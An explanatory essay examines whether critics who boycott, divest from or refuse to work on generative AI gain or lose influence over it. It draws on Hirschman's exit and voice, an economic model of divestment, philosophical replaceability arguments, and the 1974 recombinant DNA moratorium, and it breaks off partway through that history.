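# Does refusing to take part weaken or strengthen critics' influence over AI development?

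## What counts as abstention, and what counts as influence

People who object to a technology can refuse to take part in it, or they can take part and press for change from within. In 2026 that choice became a public dispute over artificial intelligence (AI). About 150 French public figures, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, called for a boycott of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), according to Clubic's *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made a similar call in September in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans had already warned, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, that critics who will not engage with the technology leave the debate about it to others.

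Abstention means declining, on principle, to build, use, fund, endorse or supply a technology. Engagement means taking part in a technology's development, use or oversight in order to change it. Both definitions depend on motive, so they exclude someone who ignores chatbots because chatbots bore them and an engineer who builds them only for the salary. The abstainer must also have been able to take part. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can bargain with technology companies, draws on the researcher Neil Selwyn's account of people who refuse to use a technology for ideological reasons "despite being able to do so in practice".

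Some people are freer to abstain than others. The artists interviewed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to avoid generative tools as a form of resistance, but employers and clients pressed them to use the tools and forced some to. Artists in that position may lose their jobs if they abstain.

A person can also abstain from one design and engage through another. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, belonged to a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release criminal defendants before trial. According to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), community organisers persuaded Barabas that modelling defendants' behaviour would make the team complicit in a larger injustice. The team instead built a tool that measured the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving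 someone of liberty.

### What abstainers withhold

Abstainers can withhold research, labour, their business as customers, creative work or data, and endorsement. Barabas's team withheld research by declining to produce a particular kind of knowledge. People withhold labour when they resign, turn down a job or refuse an assignment. Chad Whitacre, an open-source software developer, left the technology industry and called AI "the last straw" in a letter that Willison (2026) shared on his blog.

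Withholding custom means not buying or not using a product. By early March 2026, more than a million people had responded to QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, according to a Guardian article that Currier (2026) excerpted. Investors who sell their shares on principle also withhold money, so they fit best under this heading.

Refusing to be a customer is easy to confuse with withholding data, because the same person is often both a customer and a source of data. Some of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, refused to use generative tools, which deprives vendors of customers, and some removed their art from searchable platforms, which deprives developers of training material. People can do one without the other. *Data Leverage* cites research on people who had deleted an app, which found that only a minority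 tried to close their accounts or remove their personal data, so the company kept data on most of the users it lost.

Endorsement is the least tangible of the five. In July 2025 a group of teachers and academics published *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). Its signatories promised not to "spread hype at the expense of student learning" and said they could not endorse the automation of intellectual and creative work (reproduced in Furze, 2025, *The Right to Resist*). They also refused labour, by promising not to rewrite their curricula to insert generative AI. Most campaigns mix the forms in this way.

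Forms of abstention differ in how many people they need to be effective. A handful of people can delay a project by refusing to work on it if nobody else knows how to do the work, while customers would have to cancel in much larger numbers to affect a company with hundreds of millions of users. Evidence that one form works is therefore weak evidence that another will.

### Private or public, permanent or conditional

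A refusal can be private, meant to avoid personal complicity, or public, meant to change what others do. Philosophers make a similar distinction between conscientious objection and civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse to salute the flag but do not seek to abolish the salute for others. The distinction is less clear when many people object at once, since their combined effect can come close to that of organised protest. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of chatbots, made the corresponding point about AI in the feature *Nobody wants a robot to read them a story!*, saying that the word "boycott" "suggests organised political action".

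Whether a refusal is public or private affects its influence, because a company sees a private refusal only as a lost sale or an unfilled post and doesn't learn the reason for it. People who refuse publicly also make a demand. In Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Ginnia Cheng reported that campaigners organised an emergency protest around the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit the AI company Anthropic and warned that the technology could wipe out humanity. They could not have organised a protest around a silent departure.

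Public refusal is different from asking for a ban. In November 2026 several hundred scientists asked doctoral schools to forbid generative AI in the writing of theses. La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026) presented this as a boycott, but the rule would bind people who had not chosen to abstain.

Refusals also differ in whether anything could end them. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, said in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork: "Not now. Not ever". *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, published in Undark in January 2026 by Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, two professors at the Santa Fe Institute, opens with that remark. Yet Lee said the policy would hold as long as he and a colleague, Anne DePies, were in charge. A conditional abstention ends when stated conditions are met.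 The campaign group PauseAI, as Huck reported, wants companies to stop developing artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) until governments regulate it effectively, and Marcus would lift the boycott if the leading laboratories "get their house in order".

A boycott that ends when a company meets a condition gives the company a reason to change, but only if the condition is checkable. A demand that companies "get their house in order" leaves them guessing what would satisfy the boycotters. A permanent refusal avoids this problem but gives companies no reason to adopt safeguards to win the refusers back.

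### Four outcomes that count as influence

When people say that critics "had influence", they may mean any of four results:

- A project stopped. A company, laboratory or government abandons something it had planned to build or deploy.
- A safeguard adopted. A safeguard is a rule, technical limit or contract term that restricts how a technology is built or used. More than 20 US cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition by 2023, though some later reversed the decision, according to Prospect.
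- Values built into a product. The designers change what a system measures, what it aims at or whose interests it serves, as Barabas's team did when it modelled judges in place of defendants.
- The public agenda. Voters, journalists and legislators come to treat a problem as pressing, whether or not anyone has yet acted on it.

An action can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects in the United States, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. That was about as many projects as in all of 2025. The opponents were mostly using a local veto rather than abstaining in the strict sense, but abstention can have the same mixed results. By the first measure this is a large success, but blocking a data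 centre doesn't change a company's products or the values built into them. Schneier and Sanders (2026) also worried, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, that the focus on data centres obscures a larger problem, the concentration of power in AI companies.

### The counterfactual problem

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the critics' action. Only what happened is on record, so any measure of this influence depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For single events, that estimate is often little better than a guess.

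Suppose a project has a 70 per cent chance of cancellation without a boycott and an 80 per cent chance with one. If the company cancels after a boycott, campaigners will see a victory, but in seven out of eight such cases the company would have cancelled anyway. A boycott's effect is harder to measure when its target is already in trouble. The Guardian article in Currier told readers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was on track to lose $14 billion that year and that its market share was collapsing, and then asked them to "accelerate that decline". If OpenAI had changed course a few months later, it would have been hard to tell how much of the change the boycott had caused.

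The same problem applies in reverse to engagement. A safeguard that insiders negotiated may have depended on outsiders who frightened management, so anyone who studied only the negotiations could wrongly give the insiders all the credit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, Martin Luther King Jr. regarded appeals to conscience as insufficient without some coercive power, and described the purpose of direct action as creating a crisis that would "inevitably open the door to negotiation".

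Sometimes there is no single right way to divide the credit. If a company adopts a safeguard only because protesters threaten its sales and an employee has a workable draft ready, it would not have adopted the safeguard without both, so each can truthfully claim full credit. If either would have been enough, the company would have adopted the safeguard without the other, and testing influence by removing one at a time would imply that neither had any.

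Counterfactual influence can also be negative. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else will do the work that a refuser declines. A refusal changes nothing about the product if an equally careful person takes the job, and makes the product worse if a less careful person does.

### The case against abstaining

Moore and Ogbunu accept most of what critics say about AI's harms, but they argue that refusing to use AI cannot stop it and leaves people defenceless. It cannot stop AI because billions of people will not give up a widely available technology that makes their lives easier. People who abstain, they say, will lack tools that the privileged already use to write college essays or learn a second language, and will know too little about AI to resist manipulation. They compare the advice to abstain with abstinence-only sex education, which research has found ineffective or counterproductive,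 and with the attempt to eliminate Covid-19 through strict lockdowns. They want "ownership and control, not abstinence", including public experts who can test AI systems and are independent of the companies.

Both comparisons concern campaigns that needed nearly everyone to comply. They are strong evidence against the hope that AI will vanish if people stop using it, but much weaker evidence that a few hundred engineers would fail if they withheld scarce skills. The engineers do not need the whole population to join them.

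The charge that people who refuse to use AI are ignorant about it is also weaker than it looks. Carmen Mitchell and Torie Quiñonez, librarians at California State University San Marcos, answer in a zine for students that refusal "is being critical" and means continuing to ask what the tools automate and who benefits from the hype. Marcus testified to the US Senate about AI before calling for a boycott. Kagan-Kans does show that some critics have fallen behind. The magazine N+1 predicted in the autumn of 2025 that AI's progress would stall, a few weeks before three companies released much stronger models. But a person can avoid such mistakes about what AI can do and still refuse to use it.

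In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), Alice Cecile, a programmer and former ecologist, concedes the harms more fully than Moore and Ogbunu do and is more pessimistic about every remedy. Cecile writes that AI cannot be uninvented or boycotted out of existence, and that governments can barely regulate it in any way that matters. Boycotts and regulation "might help", but "they will not *work*". Cecile concludes that critics must adapt to AI, even if they need not adopt it. Cecile appears to count a boycott as working only if it would prevent the harm as a whole. A boycott that won a single contract term would fail that test but still count as influence under the second of the four outcomes.

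A narrower objection concerns consumer boycotts. Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that the worst harms come from sales to businesses, governments and armed forces, which would continue "with the same momentum" if the public stopped using chatbots tomorrow. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) makes a similar point about business customers and suggests law and regulation as alternatives. The objection seems right about consumer spending, at least where household subscriptions are a small part of a company's income. It does not apply to refusals of labour, which can directly affect military and business products. The Decolonial Futures collective also admits that it cannot prove its engagement reduces harm, just as abstainers cannot prove the reverse.

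Kagan-Kans worries about who sets the agenda, and quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who expects whoever reaches a big problem first "to set all the rules for discussion and debate about it". The technology writer Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that critics were already setting those rules. Merchant pointed to polls in which Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, and the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, sided with Kagan-Kans. The strikers are an awkward example for either camp, since they withheld their labour to negotiate a better deal.

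### The case for saying no

The Prospect essay begins with a campaign that Raphael Sperry launched in 2003 to stop architects from designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing either. The campaign faced the replaceability objection that if humane architects refuse the work, people who care less about human rights will do it. Sperry's side replied that the quality of a prison's design is secondary "when the people inside are unjustly incarcerated in the first place".

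The underlying argument is that improving a bad system helps to keep it going. Police facial recognition misidentifies women and people of colour more often than white men. Engineers can reduce those errors, but police may then use the more accurate system more widely, on the same poor neighbourhoods. On this view, refusing is only the start, and those who refuse should also help to shrink the system. Barabas calls refusal "a beginning that starts with an end". *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) finds the same idea in research on human–computer interaction, where scholars describe refusal as "generative" because it can produce new communities and ways of doing things.

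Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* also replies to the claim that AI is coming regardless. It argues that AI's spread depends on people taking part, so it is not inevitable "if enough of us don't engage". This is true, but the argument depends entirely on enough people refusing, and the essays by Cecile and by Moore and Ogbunu are largely about why that number is out of reach.

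The case for refusal is strongest when no version of a technology would be acceptable. No redesign of an execution chamber, however humane, would satisfy Sperry. The case is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because people use it for harmful, trivial and valuable things, and a different design might remove much of what critics object to. The camps then disagree on two factual questions: whether others will readily do the work that refusers decline, and whether improving a system makes it last longer or spread further.

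### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show what follows from assumptions about replaceability and bargaining, but not whether those assumptions hold. Historical cases, such as the 1974 halt to some gene-splicing experiments and scientists' refusals of weapons research, have known outcomes, but nobody can rerun them without the refusal. Recent disputes involving technology workers, artists and AI safety researchers are closer to the question, but many are unfinished, and companies have reasons to hide why they changed a policy. Experiments can isolate a single effect, such as how much worse a system performs when users withdraw their data, but they rarely cover what a company's managers then decide. Comparisons across many campaigns can find features that tend to go with success, but campaigners may choose the targets most likely to give way. Surveys and interviews depend on who agrees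 to take part, and *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* warns that the people most critical of generative AI may be unlikely to join a study about using it.

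## What formal models and arguments predict

### Exit, voice and the people who leave first

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account of leaving and complaining in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who thinks a product has got worse can stop buying it, and a member who dislikes an organisation's direction can resign. Hirschman called both exit. The alternative, voice, is to stay and press for change by complaining, petitioning or voting. Exit lowers sales or membership, so managers can tell that people are unhappy, but not why. People who use voice can explain the problem, though this takes more effort and managers may ignore them.

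Exit can also weaken voice. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first, and they are often the ones who would complain most effectively. If they can go elsewhere, they leave, and the organisation keeps its less demanding members. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who might have forced a reform sent their goods by road instead. Their complaints might have moved the railway's managers more than the loss of their business did, because the railway could fall back on public money.

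A credible threat to leave strengthens critics' influence, because managers have more reason to listen to an employee or a large customer who might leave than to one who has to stay. The threat stops adding influence once the critic leaves. Hirschman applied this point to officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War in private but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them, which Hirschman partly attributed to the officials' reluctance to resign in protest.

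A critic who never joined an organisation cannot threaten to resign from it. The nearest equivalent is an offer to take part if the organisation meets certain conditions.

### A model of votes, divestment and boycotts

Hirschman described effects that pull in opposite directions but didn't say which is larger. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, built a mathematical model to compare them, using pollution as the example. Each firm in the model is either dirty or clean. A dirty firm does harm worth h, which falls on people all over the world, so no investor or customer notices their share of it. A firm can prevent the harm by paying a fixed cost d. Society gains from a clean-up if h > d.

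People in the model differ in the weight λ (lambda) they give to other people's welfare, which ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1. The economists illustrate λ with a doctor deciding whether to have a new vaccine. Suppose vaccination is worth 20 to the doctor, costs the doctor 30, and spares other people harm worth 100. The doctor will have it only if 20 + 100λ > 30, that is, if λ exceeds 0.1.

Now take a sole owner who can order a firm to clean up. The owner pays the whole of d and values the avoided harm at λh, so the owner will clean up only if λh > d. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the firm pays only that fraction of the cost. If the firm puts the question to a binding vote, and shareholders vote as though their own vote will decide it, this shareholder will choose the clean technology if

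λ[h − (1 − s)d] > sd

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The bracket on the left is the net gain to everyone else, which is the avoided harm minus the other shareholders' part of the clean-up cost. As s approaches zero, so does the shareholder's own loss, and the condition becomes h > d for any λ above zero. Small shareholders who care even slightly about others will therefore vote for a clean-up exactly when society gains from it.

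The economists apply this to a choice the chemical company DuPont faced in 1984 between releasing a toxic substance, PFOA, into the Ohio River and paying to incinerate it. Shapira and Zingales had earlier used court documents to estimate the cost of incineration at $19 million and the social cost of the pollution at $350 million. DuPont chose to pollute. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of the company at the time, though the economists stress that they have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. The table gives the smallest λ at which each kind of owner would prefer incineration. The last row is for someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000, who owns about one hundred-millionth of every listed American company.

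| Owner | Own loss | Net gain to others | Smallest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | $19 million | $350 million | 0.054 |
| Owner of a fifth | $3.8 million | $334.8 million | 0.011 |
| Small diversified investor | $0.19 | $331 million | 0.0000000006 |

Voting works so well here because it acts like a tax. If the majority chooses the clean technology, every shareholder pays, including those who voted against it.

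Divestment has no such power to bind other people. Suppose that a fraction μ (mu) of investors announce that they will hold only clean firms. The price of dirty firms' shares falls, which gives managers who want to maximise the share price a reason to clean up. But the fall also makes dirty shares a bargain for everyone else, who buy more of them. If there are N firms, the number that become clean is

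n = μN − μ(1 − μ)d/b

where b is the slope of the demand curve for shares, or how far the price has to fall before other investors will hold more of them. As an illustration, take 100 firms and set d/b at 50. If 10 per cent of investors divest, the equivalent of 5.5 firms become clean. If half of them divest, 37.5 do. All 100 become clean only if everyone divests.

Investors must also want to divest, and it costs them something, because clean shares sell at the same price as dirty ones and earn less. In the model an investor will stay divested only if

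(λh − d)(N − d/b) + (μd/b)(2λh − d) ≥ d²/2b

For any investor who might divest, this condition is easiest to meet when everyone else has already divested (μ = 1). Even then, if λh is less than d, the first term is negative, and the second is large enough only if 2λh − d is at least d/2, which means λh ≥ ¾d. An investor will therefore divest only if they value the avoided harm at three-quarters or more of the cost of preventing it. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, λ would have to be at least 0.04, about 70 million times the level at which a small shareholder would vote for incineration. If the most public-spirited investors had a λ of 0.25, they would divest only if the harm was at least three times the cost of preventing it, and nobody else would divest at a lower ratio.

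### When each strategy does better

If most investors have a λ above zero, voting reaches the social optimum. Divestment may not, and it will not if a clean-up is worthwhile and some investors fall below the three-quarters threshold. This is because all firms become clean only if all investors divest.

If most investors are purely selfish, the ranking changes, and exit does at least as well as voice and sometimes better. The selfish majority will vote against any clean-up that costs them money, so voice achieves nothing when h > d. A committed minority can still make some firms clean by divesting, although exit never reaches the optimum.

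Exit can also make society worse off. Suppose h is 95 and d is 100, so no firm should clean up, and every investor has a λ of 0.95. With 100 firms and d/b at 50, as before, the condition for staying divested holds when everyone divests, because the left-hand side is about 3,540 and the right-hand side is 2,500. Universal divestment can therefore last, with every firm spending 100 to prevent harm worth 95. Each investor stays divested because, at that point, if one investor bought dirty shares again, a more than proportional number of firms would become dirty again. Investors this altruistic are rare, so the example is weak evidence that exit often does damage.

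With the same numbers, it is also possible that nobody divests. Divestment becomes more attractive as more people join, so a campaign can stall or spread quickly from the same starting point. Broccardo and colleagues note that persuading one large investor, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, could bring in all the socially responsible investors if the most committed of them are above the three-quarters line. Otherwise, the fund will divest alone.

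The same equations describe consumer boycotts, with the slope of the product's demand curve in place of b. When few people boycott, the price falls slightly and other customers buy the goods that the boycotters would have bought.

### How well the model fits critics of a technology

In the model, voice means a binding shareholder vote, but most critics of a technology, such as artists, teachers, users and academics, usually own no significant stake in the firm that makes it. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that workers and customers can complain, but they leave complaints out of the model. They also point out that even shareholders cannot win a vote at a company where one person controls a majority, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, or at a private company such as Koch Industries. For people without a vote, the closest case in the model is one where most investors are selfish, so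 that voice achieves nothing and exit achieves a little. The paper's main result therefore doesn't show that an engineer who stays at a company will have more influence than one who leaves.

Employees who own shares in their company may have a financial interest that weakens the voice they gain by staying. In *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of an earlier draft, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales observe that managers with stock options are too reluctant to reduce pollution because they bear too much of the cost. An engineer with much of their wealth in one company's shares is in a similar position, closer to that of the owner of a fifth of DuPont than to that of the small investor with 19 cents at stake.

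Refusals of labour look more promising than consumer boycotts in the model. If a dirty firm has trouble replacing workers who refuse to work for it, it must pay higher wages, which gives it a reason to become clean. The economists expect such a refusal to work best among highly qualified workers, whose numbers are slow to grow. They also consider a market with only one employer, which can stay dirty and hire from a smaller pool, or pay d to become clean and hire from the whole pool. If enough workers refuse, it will become clean without the refusers having to accept lower pay. Some kinds of advanced technical work have only a handful of employers, which puts them between this case and a fully competitive market.

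Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to disputes over a new technology. First, the model assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm, h, but critics and supporters of AI disagree about exactly that. Second, it assumes that everyone believes the refusers when they say they will hold out. In practice, a divestor can buy dirty shares again as soon as some firms have cleaned up, and firms that foresee this will ignore the campaign. Refusals are more believable when outsiders can check them. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of Unilever's promise in June 2020 to keep its advertisements off Facebook and Twitter until the end of the year, which anyone could verify.

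The third assumption, which the economists call their biggest limitation, is that people's values stay fixed. An exit campaign can change them. The press covers a corporate vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when the results come out, but it can cover a boycott every time a famous person joins. The economists therefore think that a highly motivated minority may do better with exit. They cite research by Brayden King, which found that corporate boycotts succeed mainly by damaging the target's reputation in the media. They add that publicity can help a bad cause as easily as a good one.

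Exit and voice can also work together in the model. An investor can leave an ordinary fund for a "green" fund, which strengthens voice in other organisations by paying to put clean-up proposals to a vote. The economists expect switching funds to do more than selling shares, because switching shrinks one fund and enlarges another, while selling shares changes only their price.

### The replaceability argument

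Neither Hirschman nor the model directly addresses the most common objection to refusing a job, which is that someone else will take it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example, the case of George, in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work, partly because of poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, but George opposes such weapons. In the extract in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, the older man replies that he is not keen on them either, but that a refusal will not make the job or the laboratory disappear. The job would instead go to someone without such scruples, who would probably pursue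 the research with more zeal.

The argument for taking the job has five premises:

1. It would be better if nobody did this work.
2. If George refuses, someone else will do it at least as quickly and as well.
3. George's refusal will therefore not reduce the harm, and may increase it if the replacement is keener.
4. Refusing will cost George and the family a good deal.
5. People should do whatever has the best consequences overall.

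It follows that George should accept. Williams thought utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, were committed to this answer, and he objected to the fifth premise. He argued that people have projects and commitments that make them who they are, and that requiring George to set his aside whenever doing so would produce more total welfare attacks his integrity.

If Williams is right, George may refuse even though his refusal changes nothing. This justifies a private refusal made to avoid complicity, but gives no reason to expect the laboratory to behave differently. Anyone who hopes to influence the laboratory by refusing has to dispute the second or third premise.

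Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, did so in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". His main example is also a scientist who considers a job in chemical weapons research. Glover accepts that consequences should decide the matter, but points out that if being replaceable justified taking this job, it would also justify working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else will always be willing to do those jobs.

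One popular reply is to ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs. Glover thinks this reply fails, for a reason the philosopher David Lyons had given. Anyone asking the question has to describe the action fully, including the fact that an equally qualified person will take the job if the scientist declines. "What if everyone did that?" then has the same answer as "what if I do it?"

Glover prefers to look for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who declines weapons work can choose a more useful project, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything as useful otherwise. A refusal on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas an applicant who lost the job to that scientist would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. A scientist who has refused can campaign against the research without looking like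 a hypocrite.

Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job in order to do it badly, working just hard enough to avoid being fired. Glover expects this form of engagement to damage the scientist, because someone who lies at work every day will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. The warning applies much more to secret sabotage than to open objection by an employee.

These side effects do not always outweigh the benefits of taking the job. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, no influence over colleagues and little chance of finding other work. The replaceability argument may succeed in this case. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might have had great effects, but most people attract much less attention.

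### Where the argument breaks down

The second premise is an empirical claim about the supply of workers, and it is often false for scarce skills. A laboratory can quickly replace one of a thousand qualified applicants, but if only five people know how to make a process work, it may find no substitute for one of them, or only a much slower one.

Even if a critic who refuses to take part can be replaced, finding a substitute takes time, so refusal usually delays the work. The delay may matter if legislators are writing rules or other researchers are working on a safeguard. If a rival is close behind and will finish the same work first, the delay matters much less, or does harm if the rival is less careful.

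Refusals can also raise an employer's costs, since it may have to offer higher salaries to attract people who have doubts, or train newcomers. Broccardo and colleagues cite evidence that workers at socially responsible firms earn less, which fits the idea that other firms have to pay people to overcome their scruples. A well-funded company can often afford the difference, so this objection is strongest for projects that were barely worth doing.

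Small effects are also easy to mistake for no effect. Glover distinguishes an absolute threshold, where the outcome changes all at once, from a discrimination threshold, where a gradual change becomes large enough to notice. An election has an absolute threshold, because one vote either changes the winner or does not. Running one electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen a blackout by a hundredth of a second, too little for anyone to notice, but thousands of heaters will make a noticeable difference.

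Glover's example of the second kind is a village in which 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each of 100 bandits steals a whole bowl, each has plainly harmed one villager. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of any single bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, also treats each bandit's share of the harm as one villager's lunch.

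The principle helps answer someone who says that their work on a large project is too small to matter. If a hundred engineers each speed up a harmful product by an undetectable amount, each is responsible for part of the result. The principle does not help when a project needs a fixed number of people and has plenty of spare applicants, because one refusal leaves the project fully staffed and prevents no harm.

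An early refusal that seems to achieve nothing may also make it easier for the next person to refuse. Glover calls this sort of effect a spiral and gives the example of a currency that people stop buying because others have stopped. A small political party can benefit from a spiral when a better result than usual persuades more people that it might win. Glover warns that it is very hard to know in advance where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so the hope of starting one is weak evidence that a particular refusal will matter.

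### One refusal compared with twenty

The following example uses invented numbers. A field has 40 experts, and a laboratory needs any 30 of them for 24 months to finish a project, a total of 720 person-months of work.

If one expert refuses, 39 remain. If the laboratory takes a month to find a substitute, it loses one month of one person's work, which the full team can make up in about a day, so the replaceability argument is nearly correct in this case.

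Suppose that 20 refuse. The laboratory can hire only the other 20, so the project takes 36 months, a delay of a year. The delay shrinks if the laboratory can train newcomers. If training takes 12 months, the 20 experts complete 240 months of work in the first year, and 10 newcomers then join them. The full team of 30 needs another 16 months to do the remaining 480 months of work, so the project ends after 28 months, four months late.

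The first ten refusals cause almost no delay, because 30 experts are still available. If 19 people have already refused and no newcomers join, a twentieth refusal delays the project by around seven weeks, because a team of 21 would finish in about 34.3 months and a team of 20 in 36. The same expert's refusal would delay the project by only about a day if nobody else had refused.

The experts who refuse can also use the delay to bargain. Suppose they offer to return if the laboratory adopts a safeguard that would add two months to the project. Rejecting the offer would delay the project by four months if the laboratory can train replacements and by twelve if it can't, so it has good reason to accept. If the safeguard would add six months, the laboratory will accept only if it can't train replacements. If the experts will never return, whatever the laboratory does, adopting the safeguard would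 add to the delay without bringing them back.

The refusal may also change who works on the project. Suppose that the 20 refusers are the only experts who want the safeguard. If nobody had refused and the laboratory had hired 30 of the 40 experts at random, about 15 of its staff would have supported the safeguard. After the refusal, none of the experts on the project do. This is Hirschman's problem in a small field. It is also an example of a selection effect, in which a group's makeup changes because some kinds of people leave or stay away. The refusers can now bargain from outside the laboratory, but about 15 of them could have argued for the safeguard inside it. If the laboratory rejects their offer and trains newcomers, it will finish four months late with a less cautious team.

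The example assumes that the laboratory cares only about time, that it has no rival and that all the refusers keep refusing. A rival with its own experts would make the delay less useful, because the refusal might only change which laboratory finishes first. Any refuser who expects the others to keep refusing may also be tempted to accept a large salary and leave the bargaining to them.

### Predictions that cases can test

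Together, the models and arguments suggest four conditions under which abstention should have more influence over how people build and use a technology. Publicity complicates all four, since a famous refuser can change public opinion without delaying anything. That influence should affect the public agenda first and a company's rules only later, if at all.

- Refusers should have more influence when they are hard to replace. Their refusal should cause a visible delay, a higher cost or a worse product. If a project loses scarce experts and carries on at the same speed, the prediction fails.
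- People who refuse together should achieve more per person than people who refuse alone, especially once too few willing experts are left to staff the project.
- Refusers who state conditions that others can check should win safeguards more often than those who refuse permanently. A permanent refusal might still stop a project if it leaves too few people to do the work.
- Refusers should gain more if they can return to negotiate and help to carry out what they agree. If the most cautious people leave for good and the project replaces them, its safeguards should become weaker.

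## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the rules that followed

In July 1974 eleven American biologists publicly gave up certain genetic experiments and asked scientists everywhere to join them. They refused as a group and named conditions for resuming, and several of them helped write the safety rules under which the work continued. According to the models, this kind of refusal should be effective.

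Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut out a piece of DNA with enzymes and splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. When a bacterium takes up the altered plasmid and divides, its descendants carry the added DNA. Drug companies later used this method, called gene cloning, to make human insulin. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain that escaped might spread among people.

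### A refusal by one laboratory

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, attended a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the result might cause cancer in people, and he contacted Berg. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a warning to the journals *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

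According to the historian Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter after talking to colleagues. Mertz had broader doubts and thought society should decide whether to pursue such discoveries. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a new professor in the department, found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. Mertz used it to make the SV40 hybrid, then destroyed the molecules in a steam steriliser instead of putting them into bacteria.

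Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), soon took up the easier method and had used it to clone bacterial genes by March 1973. By October they had cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, and Berg learned of the experiment only afterwards. Yi concludes that the suspension of the tumour-virus work gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Berg's group lost its lead, and others cloned genes anyway, though with less worrying DNA.

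Some of the scientists who wrote to ask for plasmids were planning the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years before. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. His laboratory's refusal had postponed the experiment only until the technique became easy enough for others.

Scientists already disagreed about how much caution was justified. At a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research, and that the lives it would save might justify even five or ten deaths. Berg compared taking inadequate precautions to playing Russian roulette. Blood tests then showed that everyone in Berg's laboratory had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had infected or at least reached them, although nobody had fallen ill.

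### What the Berg letter asked for

In June 1973, after Boyer described the new method at a research conference, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, but they did not refuse to use the method. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met in April 1974 and decided to do more than study the hazards.

The committee published its appeal on 26 July 1974. In what people soon called the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

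- Making new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those strains did not already have it. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

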